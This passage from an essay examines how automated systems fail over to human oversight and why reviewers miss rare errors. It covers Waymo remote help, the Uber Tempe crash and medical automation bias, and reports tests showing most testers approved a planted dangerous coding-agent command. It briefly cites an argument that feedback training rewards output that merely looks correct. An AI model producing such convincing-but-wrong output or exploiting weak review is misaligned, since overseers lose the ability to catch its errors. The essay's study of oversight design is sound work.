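Fortune (2025) reports that Koopman saw no sign of software failure in the cars and called the event an "operational management failure". Waiting for confirmation at a dark signal is reasonable for a single car, but using the same response across a fleet led to problems when one cause affected hundreds of cars.

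For example, suppose 800 cars each need help once every two hours, at unrelated times, and each request takes one minute to answer. On average, about seven requests are in progress. Twenty employees are almost always enough, because the chance of more than 20 requests at once is below 1 in 100,000. If a power cut makes all 800 cars request help at once, those 20 employees need 40 minutes to answer them all. Answering them all within two minutes would take 400 employees.

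When requests are independent, a larger fleet also needs fewer remote staff per car, because random peaks in requests grow more slowly than the average. This saving disappears when requests share a cause, just as a second inertial unit gave Ariane 501 no protection against an error in both. In February 2026, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote employees on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

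Waiting cars can then create more work. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. A queue that treats every car separately would not show which ones. The paper also argues that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard, because a car has not reached a safe fallback if it pauses in a live lane in a way no human driver would.

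Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that its cars ask less often. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that the company also forecasts demand and can increase the number of assistants. The alarm addresses an important weakness, since the first signals failed five hours before the backlog formed. But asking less often weakens a check that Waymo introduced out of caution, so the company should make sure that its cars do not cross more intersections wrongly as a result.

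These changes don't cover every shared cause. Dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in traffic after fireworks in July 2026, and some ran out of power (ABC7 News, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November the company paused its San Francisco service after several cars could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). More than 100 robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu froze at the same time in Wuhan on 31 March, trapping some passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police blamed a "system failure", and Reuters (2026) reported the next day that they were still investigating its cause.

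More staff would not make remote help fully reliable either. Several companies design their cars to pull over if the connection is too slow, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. This design assumes that the cars can pull over without remote advice. The companies also told the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote employee gave it incorrect information.

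### Choosing thresholds and fallbacks from their costs

Let *p* be the chance that a system will fail if it continues after an alarm. Let L be the cost of that failure, R the cost that remains if the system uses its fallback, and F the cost of using the fallback at all. The fallback is worthwhile if

pL > F + pR, or p > F / (L − R).

Take the detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs with 5% false alarms. Suppose a stricter threshold on the same score catches 50% with 0.02% false alarms. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every unfamiliar input causes a failure with a cost of 1,000 unless the car responds. Slowing costs 0.1 and reduces the cost of the failure to 400. Stopping costs 10 and prevents it. For a million inputs, 100 of them unfamiliar, the total costs are:

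| Policy | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ignore all alarms | 100,000 |
| Stop at the loose threshold | About 506,000 |
| Slow at the loose threshold | About 48,000 |
| Stop at the strict threshold | About 52,500 |
| Slow at the loose threshold and stop at the strict one | About 30,500 |

Stopping for every alarm from a detector with a loose threshold causes five times as much loss as having no detector. Slowing for the same alarms is worthwhile, even though 99.8% of them are false. Combining stopping and slowing works best.

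The answer depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If they occur once in 100,000 inputs instead of once in 10,000, the combined policy costs about 9,300 and stopping at the strict threshold alone costs about 7,100. Builders can't know this frequency exactly, so they should repeat the calculation over a plausible range. They can choose thresholds and fallbacks as follows:

1. List the places and situations where each fallback is dangerous, and give the system a different response there.
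2. Estimate the cost of each missed failure and each false alarm, including costs to people outside the system, such as a patient in a delayed ambulance.
3. Measure how often the detector catches each kind of unfamiliar input in data withheld from its builders, and how many false alarms it raises in normal use.
4. Calculate the total cost of each combination of threshold and response, and check whether the best choice changes when the uncertain numbers do.
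5. Check whether the fallback relies on a sensor or classification that may have caused the alarm.
6. Repeat the calculation for a shared cause that affects the whole fleet. A stop that costs 10 for one car may cost far more when hundreds of cars block the same streets.
7. Set a time limit for human help and a further fallback for when nobody answers.

For a fleet like Waymo's, the last two steps could include an exercise in which every car in a simulated city sends a request for help within a few minutes. It should also include calls from the fire department, because SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that the December surge also delayed answers on the first-responder hotline.

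## Why operators miss a larger share of errors as they come to trust a system

Many fallbacks rely on a person. A remote employee answers a car's request, a radiologist reads the X-ray that a program left unclassified, or a test driver takes the wheel. These arrangements work only if the person notices the problem, and people tend to notice a smaller share of errors when a system is usually right. This has several causes, some of which are sensible responses to a good record, so telling operators to pay attention may not help much.

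### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Designers often automate a task because they think people do it unreliably. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that they then leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In the process plants and aircraft she discussed, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and both are hard for someone who has stopped doing the work by hand.

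An experienced plant operator can change a setting with few actions, and the output moves smoothly. An operator who is out of practice tends to overshoot, and then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from a clumsy correction. Taking over also demands more skill than ordinary running because something has already gone wrong. The operator may also know little about the current state of the plant. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over within seconds must act on very little information.

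Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not reliably keep them attentive, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

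An automatic system can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank leaks slowly, a controller may open the inlet valve wider to hold the level steady, so the level looks normal until the valve is fully open. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and uses more information, the person can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. She also warned that later generations of operators would lack the experience that those of her day had gained by running plants manually. Her paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, not an experiment. But Strauch, in a 2017 paper also called *Ironies of Automation*, finds the problems she raised still unresolved. He describes an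 experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automatic one.

Too little trust also hurts performance. In one study that Bainbridge mentions, people did worse with a computer's help because they still made every decision themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

### Five causes of missed errors

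Suppose a pharmacist reviews prescriptions that a program has filled in. As the program improves, the pharmacist may start to miss a larger share of its errors for any of these reasons:

| Cause | What happens in the pharmacy |
|---|---|
| Less checking | The pharmacist opens one prescription in five |
| A stricter threshold for calling something wrong | The pharmacist reads them all but queries only extreme doses |
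| Fading vigilance | The pharmacist overlooks a doubled dose late in a quiet shift |
| Lost skill | The pharmacist no longer remembers the usual dose, because the program always supplies it |
| Output that is too fluent or complex to judge | The program gives a well-written reason based on a dozen test results |

Researchers use the term automation complacency for reduced checking of a system that has usually been right. A pharmacist who doesn't open the patient's record may be complacent. Automation bias means following a system's output over other available evidence that contradicts it. A pharmacist shows automation bias if they read in the record that the patient is allergic to penicillin but still approve the penicillin the program proposed.

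### When missing more errors is reasonable

Signal detection theory separates an operator's ability to recognise errors from the amount of evidence they require before flagging one. Suppose the operator rates how suspicious each output looks on a numerical scale. Correct outputs average 0 and wrong ones 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages in standard deviations, which here is 2. The operator flags every output rated above a threshold, *c*.

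Suppose also that a missed error costs as much as 20 false alarms, and that a share π of outputs are wrong. The best threshold is the point where flagging an output and passing it have the same expected cost:

c = 1 + ½ ln[(1 − π) / (20π)]

The miss rate is then Φ(c − 2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. For 1,000 outputs, the results are:

| Situation | Errors | Threshold | Miss rate | Errors missed | False alarms |
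|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of outputs wrong | 50 | 0.97 | 15% | 7.6 | 157 |
| 0.1% wrong | 1 | 2.96 | 83% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 20% wrong, old threshold kept | 200 | 2.96 | 83% | 166 | 1.2 |
| 20% wrong, threshold adjusted | 200 | 0.20 | 3.6% | 7 | 338 |

When errors fall from 5% to 0.1% of outputs, the operator who chooses the best threshold misses 83% of them instead of 15%. Far fewer errors get through overall, because the system makes so few. Flagging less is a sensible response to the better system. Keeping the threshold at 0.97 would catch about 0.7 more errors per 1,000 outputs, which would justify 14 extra false alarms, but it would cause 163.

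Then a distribution shift raises the error rate to 20%. An operator who keeps the threshold of 2.96 misses 166 errors per 1,000 outputs, while one who adjusts it misses 7. The operator's trust was reasonable on average but is now very harmful. If operators can't tell which conditions they are in, they may do better to stay more suspicious than the recent record justifies. On these figures, a fixed threshold of 0.97 gives a lower total loss than one of 2.96 if more than about 5.5% of outputs come from the shifted conditions.

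The operator gets some warning of the shift, because even with the threshold at 2.96, flags rise from fewer than 2 per 1,000 outputs to about 35. But an operator who now reads only one output in 50 would flag about 0.7 per 1,000, fewer than a fully attentive operator flagged before the shift.

The example assumes that errors stay equally easy to recognise, but builders may remove the obvious ones first. If d′ falls to 1 while the error rate falls to 0.1%, an operator using the best threshold misses more than 99.9% of errors.

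The same model shows how the causes of missed errors leave different traces in an operator's record. Take the operator who faces a 5% error rate:

| Change | Errors caught | Correct outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 16% |
| The operator reads only half the outputs | 42% | 8% |
| The threshold rises to 2.96 | 17% | 0.2% |
| Sensitivity falls to 1, with the best threshold for it | 71% | 33% |

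When operators check less often, their correct and false alarms fall in the same proportion. When they require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, a larger share of their alarms are correct. An operator who has lost skill, or whose system produces output that is hard to judge, raises more false alarms and catches fewer errors. A manager who looks only at the number of errors caught cannot tell these problems apart.

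Fading vigilance is harder to classify. Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that declining performance during a long watch does not always come from a loss of sensitivity. Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues replied in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings* (2017) that Thomson's group had misinterpreted earlier research and misapplied it to their own experiment. The dispute matters in practice because rest seems more likely to restore sensitivity than to correct a threshold that has become too strict. Sharpe argues in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025) that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for people. If so, a design that depends on it will eventually fail, whichever account of vigilance is right.

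### Experiments on complacency and rare targets

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions on a computer flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions, and had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

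After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability varied. Some people in the constant group had a routine that was consistently unreliable, so high reliability can't be the whole explanation. Predictability may also lead people to check less.

When watching for malfunctions was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. This suggests that the busy participants had moved their attention to tasks that seemed to need it more, rather than lost the ability to see failures. It also suggests that Bainbridge's half-hour rule explains at most part of why they missed them. But the sessions lasted only 30 minutes, so they can't show what happens over an eight-hour shift.

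People also miss rare things when no automatic system is involved. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered computer images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. They also gave up sooner when tools were rare, so part of the increase came from less searching. In later experiments with simulated baggage X-rays, Wolfe and co-authors concluded that rarity had changed people's threshold and not their sensitivity, as in the worked example.

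Fleck and Mitroff (2007) questioned how much of this effect came from failing to see the target. In their experiment, it largely disappeared when people could correct the answer they had just given, which suggests that many misses were hasty key presses. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people still often missed some kinds of rare target when they could correct their answers. An "undo" button may therefore let operators fix some errors, but probably not those that take careful searching to find.

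These results imply that a system's remaining errors can become harder to catch as the system improves. If engineers reduce a program's error rate from 10% to 1%, a reviewer faces the same drop in frequency as Wolfe and co-authors' searchers did, and may miss nearly twice the share of errors. Fewer errors would still get through in total, about 3 per 1,000 outputs instead of 16. The comparison is only approximate, because finding a tool in a cluttered image differs from finding a wrong dose in a prescription.

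### Following wrong advice in medicine

In Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment, people missed something the routine had not reported. A system can also suggest a wrong answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and co-authors (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with help from a purported AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

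| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion. That group had only five radiologists, so its figures are uncertain. The mammograms with wrong suggestions were also different from those with correct ones, so some of the gap in accuracy could come from harder cases. But the gap is so large, and varies so much with experience, that the suggestions probably account for much of it.

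Fluent text can have a similar effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and co-authors (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For one randomly chosen group, they put errors into the advice on three cases. That group averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group whose advice had no planted errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three cases, the bad advice lowered scores by about 23 percentage points on the cases with planted errors.

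All the physicians had been trained to use AI, so that kind of training did not prevent the effect. The experiment compared physicians who received flawed advice with physicians who received good advice, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. The experiment also used far more errors than a good diagnostic program would make. Frequent errors should have made people in both medical experiments more suspicious, so rarer errors might be even harder to catch.

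### Losing skill

Bainbridge's warning about lost practice is harder to test, because researchers have to follow people for months and can rarely assign them to work with or without automation. The most direct medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for growths. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced a program to highlight possible growths. It compared examinations done without the program in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

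Before the system's introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, which suggests that long experience does not fully protect against the effect.

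The study was observational, so something other than the program may have caused the drop, such as different patients or busier doctors in the second period. Even if the program was responsible, the doctors may still have been able to recognise growths but looked less carefully without the program because they were used to its help. In that case they could probably recover faster than if they had lost skill. Paying them to find every growth in recorded examinations could help distinguish the two explanations.

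Either explanation matters to a hospital if the program becomes unavailable or a patient has a kind of growth it was not trained on. A program that helps doctors on ordinary days can make them worse at finding growths when they have to work alone.

### Coding agents

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how people supervised Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, in ordinary work. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's request and the agent's stop), compared with 5% for newer users.

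Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving every step, when they rarely need to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping in when it goes wrong. This is plausible, and it is evidence against the idea that trust makes people stop supervising. But people who use the agent hundreds of times may differ from those who soon give up, so the figures don't prove that individuals change. Interruptions are also an imperfect measure of errors caught. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of these figures measures how many errors users missed.

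In *SWE-chat* (2026), a separate collection of real sessions, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5–5.2% of turns and pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, even when they relied on it to write all the code. Most of their objections therefore came after they had seen what the agent did. Objecting afterwards works for a misplaced button, which is easy to see and fix, but less well for a security hole that the user doesn't notice or a command that deletes files.

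Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a test of how often people catch dangerous commands. Researchers hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task in which the agent asked permission for its actions. Partway through, they replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. About 17% rejected it when it appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

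Claude Code's users approve 97% of such requests in ordinary use. That rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully they review, since a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. The planted commands are better evidence because the right answer was known. Users do reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Plans may give them more to disagree with, or may come up rarely enough that users still read them.

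Anthropic used the test to justify replacing most manual approvals with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers had no project of their own to protect, which may have made them careless, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Those who reached 50 requests may have worked differently from the other testers all along. Still, a miss rate of 86% for a clearly dangerous command is high enough that a company should not count a permission prompt as a strong safeguard without testing it on its own staff.

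### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had one employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the crash second by second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

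The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
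| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Two assumptions turned these changes into a fatal error. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as driving along a lane. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the woman as a new object, so its predictions repeatedly left out her steady movement across the road. The software also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her crossing from her movement, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

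People at Uber knew that pedestrians cross in such places. The company trained its operators to watch for them, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians there. As with the moon at Thule, people around the project knew about the situation, but the relevant part of the design did not account for it.

The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact but was designed to withhold braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not warn the operator when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash completely. Hard braking could not, so with 0.2 seconds left the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

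Braking without the delay would have reduced the impact speed only modestly under Uber's other limits. The car was about 22 metres away and travelling at 43 mph. The design let deceleration increase by at most 5 m/s² each second, so by a rough calculation the car would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. Had it reached the permitted deceleration of 7 m/s² at once, the impact speed would have been about 17 mph. To avoid the crash, the software needed to predict her path earlier.

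Volvo's emergency braking system might have helped, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the others. With it off, the design relied on the operator in the emergencies where Uber's software withheld braking.

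While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash. Her last glance began 6 seconds before the impact and lasted about 5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records show no interaction at that time, and her video account was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

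The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. Even if all 73 of her trips had gone perfectly, the rule of three would allow a serious failure on as many as 4% of trips. But a long run of uneventful trips can feel like much stronger evidence of safety. The NTSB described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. It also concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact. A driver who began hard braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site could have stopped in time.

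Uber had made it easier for operators to get distracted. Until autumn 2017, it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. An inward-facing camera recorded the operator, but managers seldom checked the recordings unless someone reported a problem. They still found 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018.

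### Objections to complacency as an explanation

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's weak safety procedures and failure to address complacency as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, calls the probable cause finding surprising, because the NTSB had accepted that people become less vigilant when they monitor reliable automation. It also argues that supervisors of such cars cannot be held to the standards of ordinary drivers, since their reduced performance is a natural response to the task.

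Moray and Inagaki objected to the word "complacent" itself, writing in 2000 that it blames the operator for failing to detect signals (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*). The worked example supports part of this objection. An operator who misses 83% of errors may be following the best possible policy, so a miss alone does not show that anyone checked too little. An investigator would have to compare how much the operator checked with how much checking the system's record and the consequences of a miss justified at the time.

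In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that engineers treat variation in how people work as a defect, although systems function largely because people adapt to gaps in the design. They describe operating-theatre staff who had to reconfigure a new patient monitor before every procedure so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Accident reports record what operators missed, but usually not the problems they prevented by adapting. A designer who removes operators based only on their miss rates may lose that protection.

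These objections count against blaming an individual for complacency. They are less convincing as a reason to drop the concept, because the simulator experiment and the planted commands measured missed failures under known conditions rather than assigning blame after an accident. Natural loss of vigilance also doesn't fully explain what happened in Tempe, since the operator chose to stream a television show at work, which Uber's rules prohibited.

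Uber was responsible for the crash even if she was also to blame. It had caught other operators using phones, so it could have predicted that another would, yet it relied on one person to catch errors that its software would not brake for. Managers also appear to have checked her work less than they could have. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, and investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed a recording of her before the crash.

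## Designing human review that still catches rare errors

Uber had a camera on its operator but no measure of how many hazards she would miss. A company can measure this by planting known errors. It can also change when reviewers see a system's answer, what they see with it, and which cases reach them. Most of these methods have some experimental support, but each has drawbacks, and several have failed in at least one trial.

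### Planting known errors

Airports plant fake threats through threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the scans of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes threats appear more often and gives screeners feedback they almost never get from real threats. Screeners who find a planted image learn at once that it was a test.

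*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planting targets also improves detection of real ones. The researchers asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of displays. When they mixed 50 extra displays, each with a planted T and feedback, into the 250 ordinary ones, the students found more of the ordinary Ts. In a later experiment with two target letters, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at items resembling the letter planted most often, but did not inspect more items.

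This also explains how planting fails. In another experiment, people searched for both T and O, but for some of them every planted target was the same letter. Those people got no better at detecting the other letter. An airport that plants only guns and knives may therefore do little to help screeners detect a weapon with an unfamiliar shape.

Simpler ways to make people search carefully have mostly done worse. Becker and colleagues cite experiments in which forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate their tendency to miss rare targets, and live feedback about unsearched parts of the display did not reduce it. Having two people search gave mixed results.

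Planting errors may also cause more false alarms. In the earlier signal detection example, an operator using the best threshold missed 83% of errors when 0.1% of outputs were wrong. If planted errors raise that share to 2% and the operator adjusts the threshold as if they were all real, the miss rate falls to about 29%, but false alarms rise from 1.6 to about 72 per 1,000 outputs. That is a poor trade-off while the system works well, but if a shift then makes 20% of outputs wrong, the operator misses about 58 errors per 1,000 outputs instead of 166. Becker and colleagues saw no rise in false alarms, perhaps because a T is easy to recognise once someone looks at it.

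The company also has to remove every planted error before anyone acts on it. A projected gun disappears from the screen, but a planted overdose that a pharmacist approves must not reach a patient.

### What 50 planted errors can show

Suppose a hospital plants 50 wrong doses among real prescriptions, and its pharmacists catch 35. The estimated miss rate is 15/50 = 30%, with a standard error of

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 6.5 percentage points.

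Two standard errors either way give a range of about 17% to 43% for the miss rate. If the pharmacists also caught 70 real errors in the same period, the hospital can estimate that there were 70/0.7 = 100 in total and that 30 got through. At the ends of the range, the number missed would be about 14 or 53.

Fifty planted errors are enough to reveal a serious problem but not a gradual decline. The hospital would need about 350 planted errors in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 30% to 40%.

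The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the altered ratings and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four, so a manager who plants only large errors will overestimate how well reviewers catch smaller ones. The experts often disagreed with a wrong rating without changing their own, so a test should count corrections as well as disagreements.

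*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) compared how well an automatic checker of database queries, rather than a human reviewer, caught planted and real errors. The checker's fixed rules stopped every planted error of the kinds they covered, and its AI-based checks stopped 70–90% of the planted errors they covered. The checker stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had actually produced. It also withheld about a third to two-fifths of the correct answers used as controls, so even the 43.7% overstates how well it separated wrong answers from right ones.

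Planted errors come from someone's list of possible errors, which has the same gaps as a designer's list of situations. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training AI on human feedback rewards output that looks correct to people, so the remaining errors may be the ones people find hardest to see. If half the hospital's real errors are of a new kind that pharmacists miss 80% of the time, the true miss rate is 55%, while the miss rate for planted errors is still 30%. The hospital can reduce this gap by planting copies of errors it discovered late and by having specialists thoroughly recheck a random sample of approved prescriptions.

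### Judging before seeing the answer

A reviewer who first records an independent judgement can't simply adopt the system's answer. The order seems to matter even for experts. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, reports that clinicians who saw an AI's suggestion first were noticeably more likely to defer to it.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer does not stop people from changing a right answer to a wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, then saw an AI estimate. They switched to the AI's answer in 67 of 560 assessments. Of those switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. The harmful switches made up about 7% of all assessments, but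 this rate is not comparable with the figures for radiologists who received wrong suggestions, because many of the AI's estimates here were right.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used the same order in an identification task. Members of the US public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of cases, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the West Point military academy. The cadets were not correspondingly better at accepting correct advice.

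Neither experiment shows how many more mistakes people would have made if they had seen the advice first. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites the clearest negative result, which comes from psychiatry. Three techniques meant to make people think before accepting advice failed to reduce bias in 373 participants' decisions about the risk of violence, particularly among participants less inclined to effortful thinking.

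Judging first also takes as long as working without the system, which removes much of the reason for buying it. The method suits short, important decisions, such as reading a scan, better than reviewing 2,000 lines of code. A hospital could require it for a random tenth of cases, which would limit the extra time and show how often its staff and the system disagree.

### Showing uncertainty and giving explanations

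Reviewers can use a model's confidence scores to decide where to look. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that people who saw these scores relied on the model more when its confidence was high and less when it was low. But their decisions were no more accurate, possibly because they had little knowledge that the model lacked.

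Showing reviewers the model's confidence can mislead them when conditions change. Suppose they read only answers with less than 90% confidence. In familiar conditions, 80 of every 100 errors fall below that threshold. After a hospital changes its scanner, the model makes more of its errors with high confidence, and only 30 of every 100 fall below it. The reviewers then never see 70 of every 100 errors, up from 20, and may have fewer answers to read. Colouring uncertain answers red is easy, but reviewers also need to read some of the answers above the threshold.

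Explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the problem alone. If a program flags a dose as too high for a child and displays the child's weight from the record, a pharmacist can check the warning in seconds. A paragraph of plausible reasoning about a dozen test results takes longer to read and may make the answer more convincing without making it easier to check. Columbia DBMI reports that physicians deferred to an AI particularly strongly when they saw its explanation before forming their own judgement.

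### Practice with failures and with manual work

Most operators learn a system by watching it succeed. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained people to run a simulated process plant and exposed some of them to failures of a diagnostic aid. Those people later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than people who had only been told it could fail, but their checks were still incomplete. With only 24 participants, the experiment is better evidence that such training can increase checking than of how many errors it prevents. Like planting errors, this training is limited to failures that instructors already know about.

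Temporarily returning a task to the operator may restore attention. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people monitor an automated engine display while flying a simulator. People who took over the engine task for 10 minutes detected significantly more of the automation's later failures than people whose task stayed automated. The sessions were short, so the experiment can't show how often operators would need to take over during months of work.

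Manual work might also preserve skills like the colonoscopists' ability to find growths without a program, although patients examined this way would lose the benefit of the program's help. Hospitals could use recorded examinations for some of the practice instead. For a task that people can no longer do safely, such as flying an unstable aircraft without its computers, a simulator is the only reasonable place to practise.

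### Sending only selected cases to a person

If a program flags the cases most likely to be wrong, reviewers see errors often enough to expect them. Suppose 10,000 cases contain 100 errors. The program flags 100 cases, 80 of which are errors, and reviewers correct 80% of those. They fix 64 errors after reading 1% of the cases. They miss 16 of the flagged errors, and they never see the other 20 because the program didn't flag them.

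*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this choice for the main US food-assistance programme. It compared reviewing only flagged cases with also reviewing some unflagged ones, and counted how many jurisdictions would reach an error target:

| Detectable errors that the AI flags | Flagged cases only | Flagged and unflagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 25 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 |

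Combined review with the weaker AI did better than flagged-only review with the stronger one, because ordinary review could find errors that the AI missed. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but it supports reading some unflagged cases even when the AI is good.

However, a small sample of unflagged cases does not reliably detect a shift. In the example with 10,000 cases, a random sample of 500 unflagged cases would contain about one error. If a shift halved the share of errors that the program flags, the sample would contain about three, which could easily be chance. A reviewer would have to combine several samples or read more cases.

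Breast screening provides evidence from real services. In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD trial, as summarised in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI replaced the second of two radiologists. Screening then needed half as many independent human readings and found about as many cancers, but 38% more cases needed arbitration. In the paper's own study, final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first and 85.0% when a person did. The AI's threshold produced too many false alarms, and the human second readers could not remove them all. Excessive trust was not the main cause of the lower accuracy, since second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion from the AI than one from a colleague.

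### How much warning a driver needs

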